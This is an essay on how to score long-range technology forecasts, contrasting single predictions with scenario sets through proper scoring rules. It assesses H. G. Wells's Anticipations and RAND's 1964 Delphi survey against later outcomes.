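# Scenario sets and single predictions in long-range technology forecasting

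## Single predictions, scenario sets and how each can be scored

Long-range technology forecasting is the attempt to describe, ten years or more ahead, what machines and techniques people will have and what will follow from their use. Governments, companies and independent writers have all tried it. Well-known attempts include H. G. Wells's *Anticipations* of 1901, the scenarios that planners at the oil company Shell wrote around the oil shocks of the 1970s, and recent accounts of where artificial intelligence may lead. Some forecasters say what will happen and when, while others describe several things that could happen without picking one. The lists of possibilities may have aged better than the specific predictions, but part of that impression comes from a list being longer than a single prediction. Working out how large a part requires some definitions and a little arithmetic.

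### An everyday example

A *point prediction* is a statement that one specific thing will happen, usually by a date or at a stated level. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that publishes energy statistics and outlooks, made one in *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026) when it predicted that electric cars would make up 28% of new cars sold in 2026, up from a quarter in 2025. The *horizon*, the time between making a forecast and the date it refers to, was less than a year, yet the agency soon raised the figure to 29% in *Quarterly sales of electric cars break records in several key markets* (2026). If the year does end at 29%, most people would count the 28% forecast as correct, but that judgment depends on how much error the scorer tolerates. For dated predictions, the tolerance is a *hit window*, the span of years around the forecast date within which a scorer counts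 the forecast as correct. A scorer who uses a wide window can make a mediocre forecasting record look good.

A *probability forecast* gives the probability of an outcome as a number, such as a 70% chance that electric cars take more than 28% of the market in 2026. A single result cannot refute such a forecast, but a scorer can check many forecasts for *calibration*, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen.

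A *scenario* is a connected account of one way events could unfold, and its author need not think it the most likely one. According to Parson's *Useful Global-Change Scenarios* (2008), people write scenarios to inform choices they must make before the uncertainty clears. A *scenario set* is several scenarios meant to be considered together. *Global EV Outlook 2026* has three for the year 2035. In Current Policies, which rests on laws already in force, the world's electric fleet passes 450 million vehicles, excluding two- and three-wheelers. In Stated Policies, which takes a more dynamic view of where policy stands, the fleet grows to around six times its 2025 size. In Net Zero by 2050, it comes close to 800 million. The IEA explains that Current Policies and Stated Policies are exploratory, meaning that modellers set the starting conditions and see where they lead. For Net Zero, modellers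 start from a goal and work out a path to it. The IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* (2025) warns that none of the scenarios in the agency's yearly energy outlook "is a forecast".

### Coverage against sharpness

The *option space* of a forecasting question is the set of all its possible outcomes. For the electric share of car sales in 2035, it runs from 0% to 100%. A forecast has *coverage* if the outcome that occurs lies inside the set or range it offers. A forecast of 0% to 100% is certain to have coverage, and so is a long enough list of scenarios, particularly if the last entry amounts to "or something else". Adding entries makes coverage more likely but reduces *sharpness*, the narrowness of the forecast. A point prediction is as sharp as a forecast can be, but it will almost certainly miss if the scorer insists on the exact value. So when a list of ten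 possibilities contains the outcome and a single prediction does not, this is mostly because the list has more entries.

The two scenarios in the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2019* (2019) illustrate the trade-off. The lower one, which included policies governments had announced, had electric car sales reaching 23 million in 2030. The higher one, which assumed that a campaign to make electric vehicles 30% of new sales by 2030 would succeed, reached 43 million, according to pv magazine's *Global electric car fleet may reach 250 million by 2030* (2019). The agency's 2026 outlook put 2026 sales at 23 million, so the lower scenario, taken as a single prediction, was about four years late. The two scenarios may well turn out to be right about 2030 if taken as a range, but the top of that range is nearly twice the bottom.

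Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, tell forecasters to be as sharp as they can "subject to calibration". They use a simulation of 10,000 rounds to show why calibration alone is not enough. In each round the computer drew a number representing the current state of the weather, then drew the outcome from a bell curve centred on that number. An ideal forecaster saw the number and issued exactly the right curve. A "climatological" forecaster ignored it and issued the same wider curve every time, the long-run spread of all weather. The two looked alike on the standard check of calibration, but only the ideal forecaster was much help in predicting the next outcome. A scenario set wide enough to fit any decade tells its readers no more than a climatological forecast would. At a horizon of thirty years that may be the best forecast available,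 in which case a wide range is not a fault.

When a forecast is a range, Gneiting's interval score penalizes both its width and any miss, so lower scores are better. For a range meant to contain the outcome 80% of the time, the score is 0.4 times the width plus four times the distance by which the outcome falls outside. A forecast that electric cars will make up 40% to 60% of sales in 2035 scores 8 if the outcome falls inside the range and 28 if the outcome is 65%. A range of 10% to 90% scores 32 even when it contains the outcome, which is worse than the narrower range scores when it misses by 5 percentage points.

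### The logarithmic score

When a forecast gives a probability for every possible outcome, one number can reflect both coverage and sharpness. However, scoring forecasters by the probability they gave to what happened rewards exaggeration. If a forecaster believes an event is 60% likely, saying 60% gives an expected score of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, while saying 100% gives 0.60. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews the rules that avoid this problem. Under a *strictly proper scoring rule*, forecasters get their best expected score only by stating what they believe.

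One such rule, the *logarithmic score*, is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The best possible score is 0, for giving that outcome a probability of 100%, and scores fall without limit as the probability approaches zero. (Waghmare and Ziegel reverse the sign and treat the score as a penalty, which doesn't change the ranking.) Under this rule, the forecaster who believes an event is 60% likely scores −0.67 on average by saying 60%. Saying 90% lowers the average to −0.98, because in four cases out of ten the forecaster gave the actual outcome a probability of only 10%.

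Suppose the outcome must fall in one of ten equally wide bands, such as ten-point bands of the electric share of sales in 2035. Forecaster A, like someone who makes a point prediction but allows for some error, puts 60% on one band and spreads the other 40% evenly over the remaining nine. Forecaster B, more like the author of a scenario set, puts 15% on each of six bands, including A's favourite, and 2.5% on each of the other four.

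| Where the outcome falls | A's probability | A's score | B's probability | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's favourite band | 60% | −0.511 | 15% | −1.897 |
| Another of B's six bands | 4.44% | −3.114 | 15% | −1.897 |
| Outside B's six bands | 4.44% | −3.114 | 2.5% | −3.689 |

Let the outcome fall outside B's six bands one time in ten, which is what B's own numbers imply, and let *q* be the share of cases in which A's favourite comes up. B's average score is the same whatever *q* is:

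0.9 × (−1.897) + 0.1 × (−3.689) = −2.076

A's average score depends on it:

*q* × (−0.511) + (1 − *q*) × (−3.114) = −3.114 + 2.603*q*

B does better when −2.076 is greater than −3.114 + 2.603*q*, which means when *q* is less than 1.038 ÷ 2.603, or about 0.40.

The wide forecast therefore scores better whenever the sharp forecaster's favourite comes up less than about 40% of the time. If A's 60% is accurate, A averages −1.55 and comfortably beats B. If the favourite comes up only 30% of the time, A averages −2.33, slightly worse than the −2.30 of a forecaster who knows nothing and puts 10% on every band. That forecaster also scores worse than B, despite having complete coverage.

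B's advantage depends on the six bands being as reliable as B thinks. If the outcome falls outside them three times in ten, the break-even point for A's favourite drops from 40% to about 26%. If B had assigned zero probability to the outside bands, a single outcome there would have given B a score of minus infinity. A point prediction read literally, as 100% on one band, gets the same score if the outcome falls in any other band.

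The choice of rule also makes some difference, because strictly proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, as Waghmare and Ziegel point out. The Brier score, the oldest of them, squares the gap between each probability and the result, counting 1 for what happened and 0 for what did not. Summed over the ten bands, it puts the break-even point near 38%, so between 38% and 40% the two rules favour different forecasters. Which rule to prefer is disputed. The logarithmic score uses only the probability given to what happened, and *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) makes this the main argument for always including it. Using only that probability is a drawback for dates and quantities, because A is penalised as much for an outcome one band away from the favourite as for one five bands away. Other rules in Waghmare and Ziegel's review, such as the continuous ranked probability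 score, give credit for a near miss.

### Why scenario writers leave the numbers out

Scoring of this kind needs probabilities, and most scenario sets have none. To score Shell's planners like forecaster B, a scorer has to make up a probability for each scenario and for everything outside the set. The result then reflects the scorer's judgment as well as Shell's.

Scenario writers usually omit probabilities deliberately. They often work under *deep uncertainty*, meaning that decision-makers cannot agree on probabilities or on how the system works. According to Tetlock and Scoblic (2021), scenario planners think there are so many possible futures that one can speak only of plausibility, while forecasters think the odds can be calculated. Parson agrees with the planners when the scenarios are rich, qualitative stories that their users helped to write, but is less accepting when the main product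 is a range of numbers for outsiders to use, as with global emissions. Teams producing such ranges called their scenarios "all plausible" or "equally sound", and declined to say even whether the middle of the range was more likely than the ends, or how likely emissions were to fall outside it.

Parson's best argument for stating probabilities is that without them, scenario writers leave out catastrophes, because including one without marking it as unlikely would suggest that they expect it. When Parson was writing, the sea-level scenarios in the latest report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, excluded the loss of a major ice sheet. If Parson is right, refusing to give probabilities narrows the range of outcomes a scenario set covers, even though broad coverage is supposed to be its strength.

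Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman propose a compromise in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a joint project of the research organisation RAND and the forecasting website Metaculus. Planners write scenarios in the usual way, break each into its driving forces and early signals, and turn the signals into narrow questions with checkable answers. A crowd of forecasters then puts probabilities on the questions, and the planners revise the scenarios as answers come in. The forecasters don't put a probability on a whole scenario, which can be no more likely than its least likely part.

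### Detail makes a story less probable

The probability that several things all happen is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. This is the *conjunction rule*. If a scenario has five steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, the whole scenario has a 33% probability, so it is about twice as likely to fail at some step as to come true. With ten such steps, the probability falls to 11%. Adding a step can never make a scenario more likely, although in experiments people often judge the more detailed story to be the likelier one.

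Adding events to a story lowers its probability only a little when the earlier events are very likely to cause the later ones. For example, if the first of five events has an 80% chance and each of the other four has a 95% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a 65% chance.

No one should expect a detailed scenario to come true as written, so pointing out one wrong detail is a weak criticism. But defenders must also accept that four mutually exclusive scenarios with a 5% chance each cover only 20% of the probability if readers take them literally. Any claim to wider coverage treats each scenario as standing for a family of similar futures. Unless the forecasters defined that family in advance, readers decide afterwards how large it was, and those who admire the exercise will tend to make it large.

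Single predictions are hard to score when they are vague or don't state a confidence level. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them. Anyone can check a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000, but a 1983 forecast that, up to 2000, large corporate farms with absentee owners would not account for "a significant number of farms" can't be settled because it doesn't define "significant". The forecasters also rarely said how sure they were, which matters because being right half the time is a poor record for predictions made with 90% confidence but a respectable one for predictions made with 50%.

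A hit rate also depends on how difficult the predictions are. A forecaster can raise it with easy ones, such as predicting that world population will stay above five billion. To account for difficulty, forecasts can be compared with a simple baseline, such as extending the existing trend or guessing at random. However, a random guess has a known success rate only if the possible answers don't overlap and cover every outcome, and Muehlhauser found that old long-range exercises rarely posed their questions that way.

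### What "the structure held up" can mean

People who defend an old forecasting exercise sometimes concede that its dates were wrong but say its structure held up. They may mean any of three things, none of which implies the others: its list of possible outcomes included the actual one, its causal links were right, or it led people to make better decisions.

A scenario range can contain the actual outcome even if the explanation behind it is incomplete, as electric car sales may show. The IEA's 2019 outlook gave a range of 23 to 43 million sales in 2030, and its two scenarios differed in how far governments would go with their policies and pledges. But according to the agency's 2026 outlook, 70% of the battery electric cars sold in China by 2025 were cheaper than the average conventional car, and in 2026 conflict in the Middle East drove up the price of oil. If sales fall within the range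 but cheap cars and expensive petrol turn out to be a large part of the reason, the number will have been right and the explanation at least incomplete. A reader who trusted the explanation would then look in the wrong place for the next change. Checking the number and the explanation also wouldn't show whether any carmaker or electricity company built something different after reading the 2019 outlook.

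Hulme and Dessai (2008), in *Predicting, deciding, learning*, drew a similar distinction for the national climate scenarios published in Britain between 1991 and 2002. They separated predictive success (the future turned out as envisaged) from decision success (good decisions followed) and learning success (the scenarios engaged people and taught them something). They also observed that writing scenarios may benefit participants, whatever the finished product is worth. This is a fair point, and it means a set can miss the outcome and still have been useful. But it also suits people who sell scenario exercises, so it needs evidence like any other claim. Good results are not enough, since a sensible decision can turn out badly and a foolish one well. A fairer test measures how far a plan fell short of the best result any plan would have achieved in the same future, which decision analysts call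 *regret*.

### Four questions for every case

Wells, Shell's planners and the authors of AI scenarios worked in very different ways, but the same four questions apply to all of them.

1. **Did the list contain what happened?** A yes counts for little until one knows how much of the option space the list took up.
2. **Were the dates and quantities right?** The scorer has to fix the hit window or tolerance before looking at the results.
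3. **What important was missing?** A list can contain the right answer to its own question and leave out the development that mattered more.
4. **Did anyone decide better because of it?** The evidence has to be a particular decision that would otherwise have gone differently, and it is worth more when it comes from someone other than the exercise's authors.

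## H. G. Wells's Anticipations (1901)

H. G. Wells was known mainly for scientific romances such as *The War of the Worlds* when he turned to forecasting. *Anticipations* began as a series of magazine papers and came out as a book in 1901. In the second edition (1902), Wells called it a "sincerely intended forecast of the way things will probably go" in the new century. He gave up the story form partly because fiction "permits of no open alternatives", yet he argued for one main path instead of writing a scenario set. He marked the doubtful steps with words like "probably" and only occasionally listed several possible outcomes.

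### From motor roads to a world state

Wells began with land transport because he thought its development depended very little on politics. Even a German overthrow of the British Empire, he wrote, might affect only details such as "door-handles and ventilators". He predicted that engineers would soon make a light, quiet engine, and that trucks, private cars and motor buses would follow. Bus companies, slowed by horses on ordinary roads, would then fight for the right to build their own roads.

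Wells derived the shape of cities from the speed of travel. He assumed that people would not spend much more than an hour getting to work, so a city of walkers could extend about four miles from its centre and one that relied on horses about eight. A cheap suburban service at 30 miles an hour would raise the limit to 30 miles, for an area of more than 2,800 square miles, 56 times that of the walkers' city. Wells therefore expected cities to spread out. He admitted that he had once believed the opposite. Using what he called a "rule-of-three sum", he had reasoned that London had grown sevenfold in a century and would do so again, so its people would have to live in gigantic tenements.

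Wells then reasoned from machines to social classes. Railways and factories needed more capital than their managers had, which created shareholders who owned businesses without running them. Machines also threw labourers out of work, and Wells called those who never found a new place the "People of the Abyss". A large class of educated engineers would form to build and repair the machines. The fourth group consisted of financiers, promoters, political organisers and their clerks.

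Wells turned last to politics and war. He argued that voters in such a divided society would share no opinions except patriotism, so politicians would have to keep finding foreign enemies to hold their parties together. Democracies would drift into wars that only the engineers knew how to fight, and the engineers would end up in charge. Three large blocs (English-speaking, European and East Asian) would then move towards a single world state.

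### Six claims and what happened

| Subject | Wells's words | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Motor roads | By 1910, "so many thousand miles of these roads already established in America and Germany" | Germany built its network in the 1930s, and the United States built most of its own after 1956 |
| Suburbs | Londoners in 2000 may have "a choice of nearly all England and Wales south of Nottingham" | Commuter towns spread across south-east England, but most commuters live much closer to work |
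| Flight | "very probably before 1950, a successful aeroplane will have soared and come home" | The Wright brothers flew in December 1903 |
| Submarines | His imagination "refuses to see any sort of submarine doing anything but suffocate its crew" | German submarines sank several thousand merchant ships in the First World War |
| Political leaders | "the day of individual leaders is past" | Mussolini took office in 1922 and Hitler in 1933 |
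| Eugenics | The nation that best "picks over, educates, sterilizes, exports, or poisons its People of the Abyss" will lead by 2000 | Nazi Germany went furthest in sterilising and killing people it considered unfit, and it collapsed in 1945 |

Wells described the roads more accurately than he dated them. He expected wide roads, surfaced with good asphalt or, more probably, some quite new material, with opposite directions "strictly separated" and bridges where routes met. Apart from the new material, this is close to a modern motorway. One small example, a private toll road for cars called the Long Island Motor Parkway, opened its first stretch on time, in 1908. But governments built most of the later networks, and thousands of miles of them opened decades after 1910.

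Taken literally, the claim about flight is correct, because 1903 is before 1950. But 1950 is a loose upper limit, and a scorer who treats it as a point prediction will find it 47 years too late. Wells was right about much of what aircraft would do in war. He expected them to direct the guns and bomb the enemy's rear, and he thought that once one side held the air, the fight would be between "a seeing host and one that is blind". He wrongly doubted that flying would "ever come into play as a serious modification of transport and communication", partly because unusual motion makes people sick and giddy. Airlines now carry more than four billion passengers a year.

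Wells argued that a submarine's crew would breathe foul air, see almost nothing and have little chance of hitting anything. He also thought that any ship preying on trade would soon run out of coal or be hunted down. In September 1914 a single German submarine sank three British cruisers in one morning. Wells had mistakenly treated the faults of early submarines as permanent, although in the same book he expected engineers to cure the motor car of its "exasperating trail of stench". He nearly made the same mistake with tanks. His "inductive reason" pointed to "a sort of land ironclad", but he could picture only wheels smashed by shells, and he admitted that he detested slow, heavily armoured machines. By 1903 he had changed his mind and published a story about land ironclads. The British army used tanks in 1916.

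Wells thought it improbable that a ranting demagogue would ever again become the most powerful person in a democracy. He reasoned that crowds would no longer gather to hear one, because towns were spreading out and amusements multiplying. He imagined news arriving by wire on a phonograph in every home, but did not foresee that broadcasting would give a demagogue a bigger audience than any hall could. His forecasts for Germany and Europe were better. He expected wars to leave the German Empire "shattered or weakened to the pitch of great compromises", and thought a federal Europe might come about at the opening of the twenty-first century. However, he expected an English-speaking federation to control most of Britain's non-white colonies in 2000, and nearly all of them were independent by then.

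The eugenic claim is partly a forecast and partly advice. Governments took up sterilisation, beginning with Indiana in 1907, but there is no sign that it made any of them stronger. The claim also did not follow from Wells's own analysis. He described the Abyss as "a recruited class, not a breeding multitude", which lost members through early death and gained new ones whenever machines destroyed a trade. Sterilising its members would therefore not have stopped others from joining them.

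### Which kinds of claim did best

Wells's dates and quantities were his least accurate predictions, and his date for flight held up only because it was so loose. Besides his forecast for the roads of 1910, he predicted that ships would travel at 50 or even 60 miles an hour "within the next few years". He also thought it fairly safe to assume that London, Berlin and St Petersburg would pass 20 million people, but none had by 2000.

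Wells's predictions about specific devices had a mixed record. He correctly predicted trucks, private cars, electric cookers with thermometers and military aircraft. He underestimated submarines, and no city adopted the moving platforms he imagined carrying Londoners around the Inner Circle railway at 28 miles an hour.

Wells's causal links were the most accurate part of his forecast, but only when they described the direct effects of a machine. As he predicted, faster travel spread cities out, and accurate rifles helped produce a deadlock of trenches along a frontier, although he expected a few thousand expert marksmen to hold it and the armies of 1914 to 1918 needed millions of men. His predictions became less accurate as he moved further from machines. Shareholding and engineering both grew enormously, but engineers did not replace elected governments, and there were far more democracies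 in 2000 than in 1901.

Wells came closest to offering a list in the chapter on languages. By 2000, he wrote, speakers of Italian, Spanish and Russian would increasingly be bilingual, "with French, or English, or less probably German winning the upper hand". He expected French to dominate in Western Europe. The right answer, English, was on his list but was not his favourite, as admirers of scenario sets would expect. But almost any educated European in 1901 would have named the same three languages, so this success counts for little.

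*Anticipations* sold many copies, but that is not evidence that anyone made a better decision because of it. A landowner 30 miles from London would have done well to trust the chapter on cities, but an admiral who trusted the chapter on war would have neglected defences against submarines.

### Crabtree's count

The figures most favourable to Wells come from Paul Crabtree, a retired federal analyst who scored dozens of his predictions in the magazine *The Futurist*. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Perfection* (2007), Crabtree found about 80% of them at least partly right and 60% "extremely accurate". Among the misses, Wells forecast 40 million people for New York, whose metropolitan area had 19 million, and did not foresee women entering paid work in large numbers.

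These percentages depend on the judgment of one person who already knew the outcomes. Another judge might have chosen different statements or defined "partly right" differently. For example, Wells predicted in his second chapter that St Petersburg would grow past 20 million, and in his eighth that it was unlikely to have "any great possibilities of growth". It had fewer than 5 million people in 2000, so a scorer can record a miss, a partial hit or one of each. The Wilson Quarterly also lists the rise of English among his successes and mentions French only as a possibility, which makes his forecast look more accurate than it does in the book.

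Judges can disagree widely about a forecaster's accuracy. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil reviewed 147 of his own predictions from the 1990s and found 78% entirely correct. Luu, in *futurist predictions*, put his accuracy at 7%. The two may not have scored the same predictions, but a single judge's percentage is hard to interpret precisely because judges differ in which predictions they choose and how strictly they score them.

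Crabtree's percentages also lack a baseline. Wells said that motor trucks were already delivering parcels and that cars and buses were "quite obviously coming even now", so some of his successes needed no special foresight. The Wilson Quarterly's *Has Futurism Failed?* reports that before the Chicago exposition of 1893, organisers asked prominent Americans for predictions about the next hundred years. Their answers included home telephones for the well-to-do, air travel and a world open to trade. Because Wells derived so many claims from the motor car, being right about the car also gave him several correct predictions at once, which are weaker evidence of skill than the same number of independent ones.

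Choosing *Anticipations* also biases the assessment, since people still read it partly because so much of it came true. Few remember T. Baron Russell's *A Hundred Years Hence* (1905), and Wells mentioned a bibliographer who knew of more than a hundred books and pamphlets of fiction about the future. If a hundred writers each answered twenty yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, there would be an 88% chance that at least one of them got 15 or more right and appeared to have unusual foresight. Wells was not guessing at random, and a detailed description of a motorway is much harder to get right by luck than a yes-or-no question. Still, the best-known forecaster of a period is bound to look better than the typical one. Later studies, such as Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis Longterm Forecasts Final Report*, avoided this problem by scoring many forecasters together.

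### Wise's study of American predictions

In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared predictions by many Americans with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Crabtree's figure for Wells was much higher, at 80%, but he and Wise used different standards, so the gap doesn't measure how much better Wells was.

Wise found that general technical knowledge had at best a weak relation to accuracy, and that specialists did no better in their own fields than anyone else, which makes it less surprising that a novelist could compete with engineers. Predictions of change and predictions of no change did not differ significantly in accuracy. Scepticism was therefore no safer than enthusiasm, as Wells's dismissal of the submarine illustrates.

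Americans predicted the effects of technologies significantly less accurately than they predicted the technologies themselves. This is the most awkward finding for Wells's admirers, because he is usually praised for foreseeing the effects of technologies, such as what the car would do to the city.

A forecaster can reason well about causes and still do worse at predicting effects than at predicting technologies, because a predicted effect normally needs the technology to arrive first. If 60% of predicted technologies arrive, and 75% of those have the predicted effect, only 45% of the predictions about effects come true. A fairer test of causal reasoning would count only the cases in which the technology arrived.

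Wells does not pass that test across the whole book. Cars, telephones, aircraft and mass shareholding all arrived, but most of the political effects he derived from them did not occur. His full record therefore fits Wise's finding better than his reputation does. His argument about suburbs had three advantages over his other arguments: it was short, it depended on how long people will travel to work, which is fairly stable, and the 1901 census already showed people moving outwards, as Wells pointed out.

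## RAND's expert survey of the future (1964)

Wells had only his own judgment to draw on. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) described an attempt to pool the judgment of dozens of experts about the next fifty years. Helmer worked at RAND, whose main client was the US Air Force, and Gordon was a consultant there. They used a RAND technique called the *Delphi survey*, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. Gordon and Helmer thought committees gave too much weight to persuasive talkers and to the majority, and that people dislike abandoning an opinion they have stated in public.

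### Six panels and four rounds

Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Of these, 42 were RAND staff or consultants. The other 40 included the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel received four rounds of questionnaires about two months apart and returned an average of 14.5 responses per round.

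The science panel's rounds went as follows.

1. The experts named inventions that they considered both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. Gordon and Helmer boiled the replies down to 49 candidate breakthroughs.
2. For each candidate, the experts spread 100 percentage points over a series of periods, the last of which began in 2013. Gordon and Helmer then worked out the year by which each expert gave the item an even chance. For example, an expert who put 30% on the years before 1972 and 40% on 1972 to 1978 would reach 50% in about 1975.
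3. Gordon and Helmer announced that the panel broadly agreed on 10 of the 49 items, and chose 17 of the other 39 for more questions. Experts whose dates fell well outside the group's had to explain why.
4. The panel saw the majority view next to the minority's reasons, and gave new dates.

To summarise the answers, Gordon and Helmer ordered the even-chance years from earliest to latest. The *median* is the middle year. The *quartiles* cut off the earliest and latest quarters, so half the answers fall between them.

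In the second round, the panel's median date for reliable weather forecasts was 1975, with quartiles of 1972 and 1988. That range was narrow enough to count as agreement, so in the third round panelists only had to say whether they objected. But the item did not define "reliable" or specify how many days ahead the forecasts had to reach, so nobody can now tell when the prediction came true.

Two harder items went through all the rounds. The table gives the median, with the quartiles in brackets.

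| Item | Round two | Round three | Round four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical control of heredity | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1990–2010) |
| Wide use of drugs that change personality | 2050 (1984–2050) | 2000 (1980–2033) | 1983 (1980–2000) |

For heredity, the gap between the quartiles shrank from 51 years to 20, but the question also changed, from control over heredity in general to the feasibility, "not necessarily acceptance", of correcting some hereditary defects. In the last round the panel also read a minority's objection that doctors would have to treat the embryo, which they could not reach until they learned to grow it outside the womb. The majority kept to 2000 and was right to discount the objection, because in that year French doctors reported treating infants with a severe immune deficiency by adding a working gene to cells from their bone marrow. The median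 is exactly right if this counts as "modification of genes", but if the phrase requires editing the patient's existing DNA, a better date may be 2023, when British regulators approved the first treatment of that kind.

The median predicted date for personality drugs moved 67 years earlier within a few months. Scientific progress over those months cannot explain so large a shift, so most of it must have come from the new wording, changes in who answered, or experts adjusting to one another. Gordon and Helmer admitted that they could not say what had moved the medians.

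### How a spread of answers became one picture

Gordon and Helmer wrote on their first page that they used "forecasting" to mean "mapping out possible futures", as opposed to predicting a single one. Yet two later chapters describe the worlds of 1984 and 2000 in the future tense. By 1984, they wrote, "a permanent lunar base will have been established", people will have flown past Mars and Venus, and personality drugs will be widespread and widely accepted. By 2000, people will have landed on Mars, fusion will supply energy and a universal language will have evolved.

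In the second round, each expert gave a full probability forecast, which a scorer could have graded decades later with the logarithmic score. The charts reduced each expert's forecast to a single year and summarized each item with a median and two quartiles. The chapters on 1984 and 2000 then dropped the quartiles and presented the items as facts.

The chapter on 2000 leaves out the experts' disagreement. The clearest example is commercial travel by ballistic rocket, which "will have been instituted" by then. Its median date was 2000, but its upper quartile was "never", so at least a quarter of the experts did not think it would ever become more likely than not. Disagreement on most items was less extreme but still large. Gordon and Helmer found that the gap between the quartiles was, on average, about as long as the time from the survey to the median date. For a typical item with a median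 of 2000, the middle half of the answers ran from about 1988 to 2024.

A median date also marks only an even chance that a development will have happened by then. The panels on science, automation and space also had to give dates for 90% confidence, which were typically 1.8 times as far away as the median dates. Fusion power had a median of 1986, 22 years away, so by this rule the experts would have reached 90% confidence in about 2004. The chapter on 2000 listed fusion without any qualification and combined it with a dozen or so other developments. By the conjunction rule, each addition made the whole picture less likely.

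The only probability kept in these chapters is Gordon and Helmer's estimate of an 80 to 85% chance of avoiding a third world war before 1984. They thought good policies could raise it to 95%. No such war occurred, but a single outcome cannot show whether their estimate was accurate.

### Which items arrived, and when

The final charts for science, automation, space and weapons contain 136 items, with some overlap. The items are a checklist rather than a scenario set, because all of them could have come true together. A reader can check first whether each item came true at all, and then whether it did so on time.

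In *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a look back at the study for RAND, Bauman (2020) mainly considered whether the predicted developments had happened, and counted oral contraceptives, artificial organs and automated translation among those that had. The record looks more mixed when the predicted dates are also considered.

| Item | Median (quartiles) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide satellite communications | 1968 (1967–1970) | The Intelsat network reached global coverage in 1969 |
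| Effective birth control by pill or other cheap means | 1970 (1970–1983) | US regulators had approved the pill in 1960 |
| Fusion power | 1986 (1980–2000) | No fusion plant has yet supplied a grid |
| Limited control of regional weather | 1990 (1987–2000) | Has not arrived |
| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 (1983–2000) | Has not arrived |
| Commercial ballistic rocket travel | 2000 (1985–never) | Has not arrived |

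The pill was already on sale when the panel met, so predicting it took little foresight, although the survey item also specified that it be cheap and effective. Transplants were a somewhat better forecast. Surgeons had successfully transplanted a kidney in 1954 but did not transplant a human heart until 1967. By 1984 kidney transplants were common, as Gordon and Helmer had written, while permanent artificial hearts were still experimental.

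Translation machines could count as early, late or on time, because the survey item does not specify what standard they had to meet. The science panel's chart lists items in order of median date and places translation machines between 1971 and 1975. The US Air Force was using a machine to translate Russian by 1970, free translation reached the web in 1997, and neural networks began producing translations that most people would call good in about 2016.

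The space forecasts failed more clearly. Nobody had built a lunar base by 1984 or has built one since, and no one has flown past Mars or Venus. The space panel had agreed closely about events in the next 15 years. Gordon and Helmer attributed this to the space programme's firm timetable, so the experts agreed partly because they had all seen the same plans. NASA's budget peaked in 1966, and the last astronauts left the Moon in 1972.

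The population panel was also far off. It forecast 4.3 billion people for 1984, when there were nearly 4.8 billion, and 5.1 billion for 2000, when there were about 6.1 billion. It forecast 8 billion for 2100, but as Bauman noted, the population had reached 7.8 billion by 2020, about 80 years earlier.

A forecast of constant growth would have been more accurate than the panel's for the world population in 2000. Gordon and Helmer's figures imply a population of about 3.1 billion in 1963. Growth of 2% a year, roughly the rate at the time, would have produced 6.4 billion in 2000, which is 0.3 billion too high, whereas the panel's forecast was 1 billion too low. The experts knowingly departed from the trend. The middle half of their forecasts lay entirely below it, because they expected birth control to spread and food shortages to slow the fall in death rates. They were right that growth would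 slow, but they expected it to happen too soon. Over a longer period the trend does much worse, since 2% a year leads to almost 47 billion people in 2100.

When Mullins scored 61 forecasts from the study in 2018, only 11 counted as successes.

### What the list left out

Gordon and Helmer conceded that such a study "cannot hope to uncover the unexpected, spectacular, unanticipated breakthroughs". It could only narrow the dates of things that people could already extrapolate from the present. One respondent went further and wrote that the future depends on "discoveries as yet unmade and inventions as yet uninvented".

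That is a fair warning, but the panels had imagined some of the most important developments missing from the final charts. In its second questionnaire, the automation panel considered pocket-sized high-speed computers and a permanent telephone number for each person. The science panel considered shrinking electronics to the molecular level. Somebody on the panels had thought of something close to the mobile phone, but the survey procedure left all three ideas off the charts, which do include telepathy, mind reading and the control of gravity.

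Gordon and Helmer chose which disputed items to pursue and dropped some they thought unimportant. They later regretted this and wrote that they should have pressed harder for the reasons behind minority opinions, which might have led them to keep items they had rejected early. A method that reports the median tends to lose unusual ideas, which are the ones a forecaster most needs for broad coverage.

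Other subjects never came up. The final charts include deliberate control of the weather but not the warming of the climate by fossil fuels. Gordon and Helmer also wished they had set up a panel on international relations. The war panel dealt with part of that subject, but in its proposals it took the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union for granted, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

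### Is agreement evidence of accuracy?

When Gordon and Helmer asked a question more than once, the final gap between the quartiles was typically five-eighths of the first. Answers usually converge like this in Delphi surveys. Dalkey (1968) reported in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that, in a series of RAND experiments, opinions converged markedly in most cases and a wide initial spread shrank with each round.

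Convergence brings a group closer to the truth if the experts who know least move furthest and those who know most stay where they are. Answers can also converge for several other reasons, most of which were present in 1964. Only experts with outlying dates had to write an explanation, so moving towards the group saved work. Gordon and Helmer themselves described the feedback as a mild form of "anonymous social pressure". Participation also changed between questionnaires. On the science panel, 47% of participants answered just one, and no more than 40% of any panel answered all four.

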